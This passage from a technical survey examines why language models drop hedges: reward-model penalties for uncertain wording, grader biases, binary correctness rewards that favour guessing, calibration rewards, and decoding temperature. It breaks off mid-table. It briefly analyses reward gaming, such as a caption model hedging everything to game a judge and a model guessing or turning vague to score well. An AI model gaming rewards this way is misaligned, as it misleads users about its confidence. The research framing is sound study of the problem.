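### An ideal order for right, wrong and hedged answers

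A reward model shouldn't treat every hedge alike. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a reward model that can do the task should rank four kinds of answer. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $+U$ for an added expression of uncertainty, the order is

$$r(C)\;\ge\;r(C{+}U)\;\ge\;r(I{+}U)\;\ge\;r(I).$$

A direct correct answer ranks first because a hedge would add nothing useful to it. A hedged correct answer ranks above any wrong answer because correctness should matter more than hedging. A hedged wrong answer ranks above a direct wrong one because the hedge gives the reader some warning.

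This order seems sensible, but it doesn't determine when a chat model should hedge. Let $a$ be the reward a model loses by hedging a correct answer and $b$ the reward it gains by hedging a wrong one. A model that is right with probability $c$ earns more by hedging when

$$(1-c)\,b>c\,a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c<\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, hedging raises the expected reward only when the model's confidence is below 50%. If hedging a wrong answer gains three times as much reward as hedging a correct one loses, that threshold rises to 75%. Both reward models could follow Fein and colleagues' order perfectly and still train very different habits, so developers have to get the sizes of the gaps right as well as the ranking.

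The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested didn't follow the order. Four were recent and performed near the top of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The fifth was the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, which is built on the language model DeBERTa. The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, exam subjects, trivia and general reasoning. Plain answers read "The answer is" followed by the answer, and hedged ones began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

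The first two columns of numbers below are simple averages over the four question sets. An ideal reward model would score 100% in both.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
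| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork Llama 8B ranked first on RewardBench 2 when the researchers ran their tests, but on mathematics questions it scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. A chat model trained on such scores would usually get a higher score for an unhedged wrong answer than for the right answer with this hedge.

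The first column matters most for confident errors. When both versions were wrong, the plain one usually still scored higher. In the notation above, $b$ was mostly negative, so hedging usually lowered the reward whether or not the answer was correct. If the average scores followed the same pattern, a chat model would gain nothing by hedging, however unsure it was.

Some of the reward models showed some tendency to favour hedged answers when they couldn't identify the correct one, which is when caution is appropriate. On the trivia set PlausibleQA, the Allen Institute model scored a direct correct answer above its hedged version 85% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, but only 24% of the time when it couldn't. On mathematics, it favoured the direct version almost every time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer.

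The older DeBERTa model had the smallest penalty, even though Zhou and colleagues found a very large gap in the same model. Its accuracy on these questions was already close to chance, so it had little to lose. The contrast also shows that a reward model's scores for unfinished replies don't predict very well how it will score complete ones.

All these results depend on one strongly worded template, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which expresses doubt twice and sounds strange before the answer to a simple sum. Reward models might penalise a single "probably" in a long explanation much less. The template also makes a very short answer several times longer, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalise extra length. But length can't explain every penalty, because the DeBERTa model penalised the hedge even though it strongly favoured longer answers in their separate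 length test. A neutral opening of the same length would have been a cleaner comparison.

### Vague answers without hedges

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models also favour vague answers, although we might expect models that penalise doubt to favour precise claims. A vague answer makes many broad claims without giving much detail about any of them. A specific answer about the benefits of exercise might explain that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague version reads "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

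A model that is unsure of a claim can make its answer safer by saying that the claim may be wrong, or by replacing it with a vaguer claim that is harder to get wrong. For example, a model unsure about Nouakchott could write that Mauritania's capital is its largest city and lies near the Atlantic coast. This answer contains no hedges, so the model avoids the penalty for hedging as well as the risk of naming the wrong city. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to disprove.

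Such an answer needn't be overconfident. If the model has high confidence that the capital is near the coast, an unhedged statement matches that confidence, and the faithfulness score would not penalize it. But the reader gets less information, and no sign that the model left something out because it was uncertain.

To compare reward models with people, the researchers had GPT-4o make answers to 100 questions about language technology vaguer, then make the vague versions more specific again. Both versions being compared were therefore GPT-4o rewrites. Four reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the cases.

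Three of the authors judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge. The gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between experts and the less specialised raters whose choices usually train reward models. The reward models may also have favoured the vague texts for their structure. In the example the paper prints, the vague answer is a series of labelled headings, and in a separate test the same models chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time.

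Crowdworkers judged the other features. Reward models chose the longer version of an answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for crowdworkers, and the version with more technical jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 21%. The models' preference for structure largely matched the crowdworkers'.

The jargon result suggests how a reward model can acquire a preference that its raters don't have. In the 2,500 training examples the researchers examined, raters chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had it, which is not far from the reward models' 47.5%. The people in the controlled test differed from both, but they saw jargon added to an answer that was otherwise much the same. In ordinary data, jargon may often accompany real expertise, so raters could be rewarding the expertise.

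Wrong answers contain hedges more often than right ones, so a reward model that can't check the facts may learn to treat "I think" as a sign of a bad answer. It would then penalise the phrase in good answers too. The reward model would have created this penalty even if raters had never minded hedges, and the exponential in the tuning step would enlarge it.

### Penalising hedges on purpose

Some developers build the penalty in themselves. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write image captions, with a reward based on comparing the claims in different captions. A model can game such a judge by hedging everything, so the method reduces the reward for each hedge beyond a quota:

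$$R\leftarrow R\cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\;n_{\mathrm{amb}}-n_{\mathrm{free}})}.$$

Here $n_{\mathrm{amb}}$ is the number of uncertain phrases and $n_{\mathrm{free}}$ is the number allowed, which grows with the length of the caption. One extra hedge reduces the reward by about 9.5%, and five reduce it by 39%. The developers chose the penalty's strength without tuning it separately.

The quota allows occasional doubt, and some safeguard against blanket hedging is reasonable. But the formula counts hedges whether or not they are justified. A caption for a blurred photograph could lose reward for correctly describing several details as uncertain, while a caption that stated guesses about those details without uncertain phrases would lose nothing under this rule.

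### Retraining the reward model

The best evidence that a reward model's bias reaches the chat model comes from changing the reward and training again. Leng and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, which they call PPO-M, they made four copies of each training pair by attaching a high score $h$ or a low score $l$ to both the chosen and the rejected answer. They then trained an existing reward model further with the loss

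$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CRM}}=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The first term rewards high confidence more than low confidence on chosen answers, and the second does the reverse on rejected ones. The method needs no answer key because it uses the raters' choices as a stand-in for correctness.

The researchers tested the new reward model by training Llama 3 8B with it. They also trained a control version on the same prompts, including the same questions about confidence, but with the original reward model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the control had a calibration error of 25.5 percentage points when it reasoned step by step. The new reward model reduced this by 6.44 points, to about 19, and raised accuracy from 74.3% to 77.0%.

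Since only the reward model changed, this is causal evidence that reward models affect how much confidence a chat model states. But the improvement is smaller than it first appears. The control's accuracy and calibration error add up to almost 100%, so it must have stated nearly full confidence on almost every problem. If the corrected model was still overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 96%, and roughly 2.7 points of the reduction in calibration error came from better accuracy and only 3.7 from lower confidence.

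Their other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If an answer scores 1 point below average, stating 90% confidence lowers its reward by another 0.8 points, while stating 10% raises it by 0.8. For an answer 1 point above average, the adjustments reverse.

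This removes the automatic advantage of sounding sure, but it doesn't directly reward accurate percentages. If an answer is likely to be above average, the formula gives the highest expected reward for stating 100% confidence, even when the model is only 60% sure. It also rewards a model for predicting the reward model's score, which may not match the truth.

On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C reduced the calibration error to 4.6 points, from 17.3 with ordinary PPO. The model became less overconfident on average, but its stated confidence scores hardly got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC, which measures this separation, rose only from 0.582 to 0.584.

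A DPO version of the recalibrated loss did better on this point. With step-by-step answers to GSM8K, it raised Mistral 7B's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72, while ordinary DPO on the same additional data reached 0.60. The recalibrated version also cut calibration error from 41.8 points to 18.9. So changing the preference signal can improve how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as its overall level of confidence, though it didn't in every experiment.

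Prompts told all of these models to state a number, and Leng and colleagues didn't count hedges. A model could learn to put "Confidence: 4" after a doubtful answer and still write the answer as a plain statement. Their experiments show that rewards affect stated scores, which makes a similar effect on hedges plausible.

### Removing an uncertainty direction

Fein and colleagues worked on the penalty for hedges itself, without retraining anything. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the whole text as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf h$. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction $\mathbf p$ that separates the two kinds of wording. They then removed that direction from each new text:

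$$\mathbf h_{\mathrm{new}}=\mathbf h-\alpha\,(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the new list has no component along the hedging direction $\mathbf p$. If the final score is a weighted sum $\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h$, removing that component changes the score by $-(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf p)$. The correction is therefore largest for texts that lie far along the hedging direction, and it is zero if the score did not depend on that direction.

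The average loss of accuracy from hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and individual models ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The reward models therefore didn't need a preference for direct wording to keep their general ability to pick the better response.

The preferences that remained after the correction depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On PlausibleQA, the corrected Skywork Llama 8B scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one 74% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 23% when it couldn't. Before the correction, the figures were 99% and 87%. The model apparently already had the information needed to reward hedges sensibly, but a general bias against hedged wording mostly masked it.

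The researchers found the direction using a single template, so the correction might have affected only that phrase. To test this, they examined 257 cases from RewardBench 2 in which the correction changed the reward model's choice. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. Responses chosen after the correction averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for those chosen before it. The correction does affect ordinary text, though the difference is modest and depends on another model's ratings.

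Removing too much can destroy useful information. In a related test, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured whether each reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork Llama 8B from 0.35 to 0.13. With $\alpha=1.5$, the correlation fell to almost zero for both. A reward model's response to confidence can be partly bias and partly knowledge, and a single correction may not separate them.

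This intervention is causal evidence about reward models' scores. Fein and colleagues didn't train a chat model on the corrected scores, so their results don't show how many hedges such a model would produce. An experiment could measure this by tuning two copies of a chat model, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version, and counting their unprompted hedges on questions they get right and wrong.

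A test of a correction for hedges would also need to check for new biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can redirect the pressure of training toward another, so a model that no longer gains from avoiding hedges might gain from being vague or long. Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected several biases at once by adding training pairs in which a good answer beat a version of the rejected answer that they had made longer, vaguer or more full of jargon. The rate at which the reward models chose vague answers fell from 61% to 38.5%, and their RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. Combining such pairs with a correction for hedges would leave a model fewer ways to score well without expressing its uncertainty.

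## Rewards for correct answers

A model could learn to answer without hedging even if no human rated its answers. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program typically gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model sometimes earns the point by guessing but never by answering "I don't know." Most benchmarks that developers use to compare models score answers the same way.

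Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a short proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a model gives Nouakchott a 60% chance of being the capital of Mauritania. Answering "Nouakchott" has an expected score of 0.6, and answering "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score even when the model has almost no information, since a random date for a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003. Whatever probabilities a model assigns, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so the best guess always has an expected score above zero.

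The same researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its scoring guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models, although the scores don't adjust a model's weights as a training reward does. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy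 would choose o4-mini. The example shows that accuracy scores can reward guessing, but not how much of any model's guessing this incentive caused.

### Charging for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above $L/(1+L)$. A reader gains by relying on an answer above the same threshold. The threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is zero. Some newer tests, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS, take abstention into account, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026).

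Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the scoring rule, so that a model can guess in an exam and hold back elsewhere. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but at penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

Changing the stakes hardly affected how often smaller open models abstained. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters from four open training pipelines. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 points.

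The models seem to have responded much more to the prompt's wording than to the incentive it described. A request for brevity cut abstention from 20% to 9%. Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the tuned model answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when the prompt included "Keep your reply to a few words."

### A hedge is not an abstention

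The 2025 paper claims that right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit to answers that express uncertainty. But its proof covers only abstentions, and its discussion lists hedging as a separate way to signal doubt. A hedged answer such as "I think it's Nouakchott" still names the city, so a grader can mark it right. The table gives the expected scores for a model that is 60% sure.

| Reply | 1 or 0, hedges ignored | 1 or 0, hedged answers rejected | Penalty of 3 for errors, hedges ignored |
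|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Nouakchott" | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| "I think it's Nouakchott" | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle column gives the model an incentive to drop the hedge. The last column favours "I don't know" but, like the first, gives hedged and unhedged answers the same score. Penalties for errors could therefore reduce the number of unhedged wrong answers without teaching the model to say "I think".

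If the grader ignores hedges, the reward gap between hedged and plain answers is zero, and the equation for preference tuning predicts no change in how often the model hedges. Training could still change the rate by accident, because a typical update makes every word of an attempt more or less likely depending on that attempt's result. An opening such as "I think" will become rarer if attempts that start with it are wrong more often than others, and more common if they are right more often, as the old davinci model's answers were when they opened with a hedge.

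### How graders treat hedged answers

Whether a hedged answer is rewarded depends on the grader. A program that requires an exact match would reject "probably Nouakchott" if the answer key has only "Nouakchott", whether or not its developer meant to discourage hedging.

Language models that grade answers follow written instructions, which vary. The SimpleQA instructions, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reproduces, permit hedging as long as the reply contains the full correct answer and nothing that contradicts it. A hedged wrong answer counts as wrong. *AgentGym2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses the same wording for its search tasks, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* tells its grader to ignore linguistic cues. A grader that followed any of these instructions would give an answer the same grade with or without hedges.

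*Cortex* (2026) leaves more room for a penalty for hedging. It describes its "not attempted" grade as covering uncertainty and refusals, but the grading instructions mention only replies that admit ignorance, refuse or are too vague. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" could plausibly be graded "correct" or "not attempted".

Graders may also penalise hedges that they should ignore. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added hedges or boosters to the answers, and people checked the edits. Five language models then graded each version against a reference answer. These are the results for the half of the answers that GPT-4 wrote.

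| Grader | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain | Wrong answers accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Four of the five graders accepted fewer answers of both kinds when they contained hedges. Take a model that is right 60% of the time. With GPT-4o as the grader, its plain answers would earn an average of

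$$0.6\times0.927+0.4\times0.179\approx0.63,$$

and its hedged answers about 0.49. That gap of 0.14 looks small, but in the equation for preference tuning, with $\beta=0.1$, it would cut a hedging rate of 30% to just under 10%. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, the same hedges would gain about 0.02. Two graders from one company would thus train opposite habits.

All five graders are now old, and the hedges were often heavy, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". The penalty was also smaller on the other half of the answers, from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, where GPT-4o accepted 88.9% of unhedged correct answers and 82.3% of hedged ones. So a grader can penalize hedging even when the grading rule doesn't, but current graders may do so less.

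Hedges barely affected the accuracy of human graders, whose verdicts on a sample of 100 answers were correct 87.3% of the time for plain versions and 87.0% for hedged ones. A reference answer may protect model graders from the bias against hedges. Llama 3 70B lost only 3 points in the table, where it had a reference answer. It had none when it compared replies from a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model, and it preferred the stronger model's replies 58.6% of the time when they were plain and 22.8% when they contained hedges.

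### Rewarding accurate confidence

A correctness reward can also include a term for confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a=1$ for a right answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at 100% earns −1, and a wrong answer at 0% earns 0. If the answer has a probability $c$ of being right, the expected reward is

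$$c-c(1-q)^2-(1-c)q^2,$$

which is highest at $q=c$. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, saying 60% earns $0.6-0.096-0.144=0.36$. Saying 100% earns $0.6-0.4=0.20$.

When the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward simplifies to $c^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every scoring rule has this property. Under a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. The Brier version still encourages guessing, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, but the model earns more by reporting that its confidence is low.

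The researchers trained one copy of the base Qwen2.5-7B model with the plain correctness reward and another with the calibration reward. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts in two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They repeated the comparison with 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and the calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence, first on the kind of task used in training and then averaged over other tasks.

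| Training data | Model | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
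| Mathematics | Calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The calibration reward greatly reduced calibration error compared with the plain reward, with little or no loss of accuracy. The plain reward improved calibration on the tasks used in training but worsened it on the other tasks. Puri, in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, describes ordinary reinforcement learning as actively hurting calibration, which is true only of the other tasks.

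On HotpotQA, accuracy and calibration error add up to 1.00 for the model trained with the correctness reward, so it must have stated almost 100% confidence on nearly every question. If the base model was overconfident throughout, the same sum implies that its average confidence was about 93%. Training with the correctness reward apparently raised stated confidence by about 7 points on every task. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank there, but it grew on other tasks because accuracy hardly changed.

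The model's stated confidence had also become no better than chance at identifying errors, with an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA. The token probabilities of the same model's answers reached 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for the stated confidence of the model trained with the calibration reward. Training for correctness had left information about likely errors in the token probabilities, but the model's stated confidence didn't reflect it.

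The model with the calibration reward practised stating its confidence during training, while the second model first did so when the researchers tested it. Asking the second model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the calibration-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis. Prompting alone therefore can't explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice.

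None of this put hedges into the answers. The model wrote its answer, its analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in separately labelled fields, and on HotpotQA the answer had to match the key exactly, so an answer containing "probably" would have been marked wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same Brier reward and adds the confidence that a model expresses in its reasoning, but again as a calibration signal. To reward hedges in this way, a developer would first have to assign each phrase a probability, so fine-tuning on answers with matching hedges is still the more direct method.

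### Doubt in the reasoning and in the answer

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a reward for correctness usually depends only on the answer. The reasoning can therefore express doubt at length without penalty, and the model can then state its conclusion without hedging.

The doubt a model expresses in its reasoning may be informative. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) describes a method that estimates a model's uncertainty by comparing the hedging words in its reasoning with words for checking an answer. The method needs a separate word list for each model because their vocabularies differ.

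Expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning don't necessarily mean it has low confidence in its answer. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, studied seven models on multiple-choice questions. To measure confidence, they added "So, the answer is" after each model's reasoning and read the probability of the option it chose. They then looked for phrases in the reasoning that predicted this probability. All seven models were overconfident. "Maybe" and "perhaps" were among the phrases associated with higher confidence, while phrases about checking for mistakes were associated with lower confidence.

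The team then told the models to avoid the phrases that predicted high confidence and, in a separate test, to use them. Both instructions reduced the calibration error in five of the seven models. Opposite instructions should have had opposite effects if the phrases themselves caused the overconfidence, so something else in the new prompts probably explains much of the improvement.

Longer reasoning can raise a model's confidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models are typically overconfident and become more so as they reason more deeply, though asking them to review their reasoning can help. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) offers an explanation based on experiments with models that answer questions about images. As the reasoning approaches a conclusion, the words of that conclusion become easy to predict, whether or not it is correct. The probability of the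 final answer rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Hedges may become less likely for the same reason, because an unhedged answer follows naturally from reasoning that has already reached a conclusion.

These models may express doubt in their reasoning and then leave it out of the final answer. That would fit how they are trained, but it is a guess. These studies measured probabilities or stated confidence, and no study found so far counts hedges in both the reasoning and the final answer.

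Training for correctness can change the wording of the reasoning, as the rise of "wait" in OLMo 3 suggests. *Inherited, Not Invented* also describes a test of whether the word signaled a mistake. The researchers planted arithmetic errors in some solutions and checked whether the model responded with "wait" or a similar phrase. After reinforcement learning, the model's use of these phrases better distinguished errors from correct steps, but it also used them more readily in general.

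The reward alone didn't determine this result. When the researchers used a different reinforcement learning recipe on a base model that already wrote "wait", the word did not become more common. In another experiment, their recipe erased the word from a model that had learned it through fine-tuning. Expressions of doubt can evidently become more common, become less common, or stay the same when a model is rewarded for correctness. Counting hedges in OLMo 3's final answers before and after this training would show whether the answers lose hedges while the reasoning gains expressions of doubt.

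## Decoding, prompts and the chat format

Hedges can also disappear after training, when a decoding program turns the model's probabilities into an answer. Those probabilities depend on the text before the answer, including the user's request and any instructions from the developer. Developers can change both the program and the instructions without retraining the model.

### How sampling can remove hedges

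The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. The alternative is to draw at random, so that a token with a probability of 0.2 comes up a fifth of the time. Temperature adjusts the odds of the draw. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying the output of language models, gives the usual formula:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the draw uses the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Low temperatures therefore widen the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and near zero the draw becomes greedy.

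There are many ways to hedge, which puts hedges at a disadvantage when the temperature is low. Suppose a model gives one plain opening a probability of 0.6 and twenty different hedged openings 0.02 each. Hedges then appear in 40% of answers at a temperature of 1. At other temperatures their share is

$$\frac{20\times 0.02^{1/T}}{0.6^{1/T}+20\times 0.02^{1/T}},$$

which is about 0.02% at a temperature of 0.3. Greedy decoding never produces a hedge, because no single hedge is more likely than the plain opening.

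However, the program picks one token at a time, not a whole opening. "I think", "I believe" and "I'm not sure" all start with "I", so their probabilities add up at the first step. If all twenty hedges start with "I", that token has a probability of 0.4. The plain answers may also be split, for example between "It's", "The" and "Nouakchott" at 0.2 each. The table shows how often the model would hedge in each case, assuming that every answer starting with "I" contains a hedge.

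| Temperature | Twenty separate hedges, one plain opening | Hedges share "I", one plain opening | Hedges share "I", three plain openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 36% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 31% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.02% | 21% | 77% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the last column, a lower temperature makes hedges more common. Sampling can therefore remove hedges or make them more common, depending on the model's probabilities for the first token.

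Two other common settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With twenty separate hedges at a temperature of 1, keeping the top ten tokens would lower the hedging rate from 40% to 23%, and a top-p threshold of 0.9 would lower it to about 35%.

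*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) points out that temperature doesn't change a model's knowledge. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) describes choosing a temperature as effectively using a different language model. In the Mauritania example, the model's knowledge is the same at every temperature, but readers could see a hedge in two answers out of five or in almost none, depending on the temperature.

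### What temperature experiments have found

No experiment found so far has varied the temperature and counted hedges. In a related test, reported in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models logic problems to label "True", "False" or "Unknown" and raised the temperature from 0 to 2. The share of "Unknown" answers rose by at most 7.4 percentage points. But "Unknown" is a single label, so its probability isn't divided among many phrasings, as the probability of hedging can be. The test also excluded some models because they don't let users set the temperature.

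In the stylistic benchmark by Milička and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo was run in a mode that continues a text. It stayed close to the human authors' style at a temperature of 1, but came second to last in the overall English ranking at a temperature of 0. Other models mostly had similar styles at both temperatures, and the researchers found no systematic effect of temperature. They measured style across dozens of grammatical features, so even the GPT-3.5 result doesn't show whether hedges disappeared.

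Temperature probably has less effect on chat models than on base models because chat models have fewer likely options to choose from. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, which for a single step is

$$B=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr).$$

The branching factor is 1 if one token has all the probability and 4 if four tokens are equally likely. It is about 6.5 in the example with twenty separate hedges. Yang and colleagues found that base models' branching factors, averaged over the steps of an answer, were usually two to five times as high as those of their tuned versions. At the start of an answer, the gap could be tenfold, such as 12 compared with 1.2.

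A model choosing between two openings has a branching factor of 1.2 when it gives one of them a probability of about 95%. If the other opening is a hedge, the model hedges in only about 5% of answers at a temperature of 1, so lowering the temperature can remove few hedges. However, Yang and colleagues' measurement may have missed some rare hedges, because they used a top-p threshold of 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens.

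They also tested how much decoding affects accuracy on science and mathematics questions. Moving from fairly cautious settings to unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1 lowered the accuracy of the base Llama 3 70B from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of the tuned version only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The accuracy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, also tuned, fell further, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

In a similar test of variety, reported in *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a tuned Qwen3 model answered 200 questions ten times each. All ten answers had similar wording on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 30% at a temperature of 0.7 and up to 33.5% with top-p sampling. The paper concludes that the similarity comes from the probabilities the model has learned. That is plausible, but every alternative setting in the test narrowed the choice of tokens, so none could be expected to increase variety. A temperature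 above 1 would have been a fairer test.

Low temperatures may have kept some hedges out of the answers in the studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Sadi and colleagues, but the models in the *MetaFaith* study often wrote no hedges even at a temperature of 1.

### Comparing checkpoints with the same settings

Decoding also can't explain why two checkpoints hedge at different rates if researchers gave both the same prompts and sampled them in the same way. The difference must come from the token probabilities, which differ only because training changed the weights.

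Decoding settings can exaggerate the difference between two checkpoints. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, one checkpoint starts 55% of its answers with a hedging token and 45% with a plain one, and further training reverses those figures. At a temperature of 0.3, the hedging rate falls from 66% to 34%, and under greedy decoding it falls from 100% to zero. A team that used only greedy decoding could conclude that training had eliminated hedges when it had only made them slightly less likely. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would show how much the model itself had changed.

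### What the chat template adds

Researchers who compare a base model with a chat model often change the format as well as the weights, because they use a chat template only for the chat model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by testing each tuned model with and without its template.

The study used six pairs of base and tuned models and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the four answer letters on MMLU. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points.

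| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
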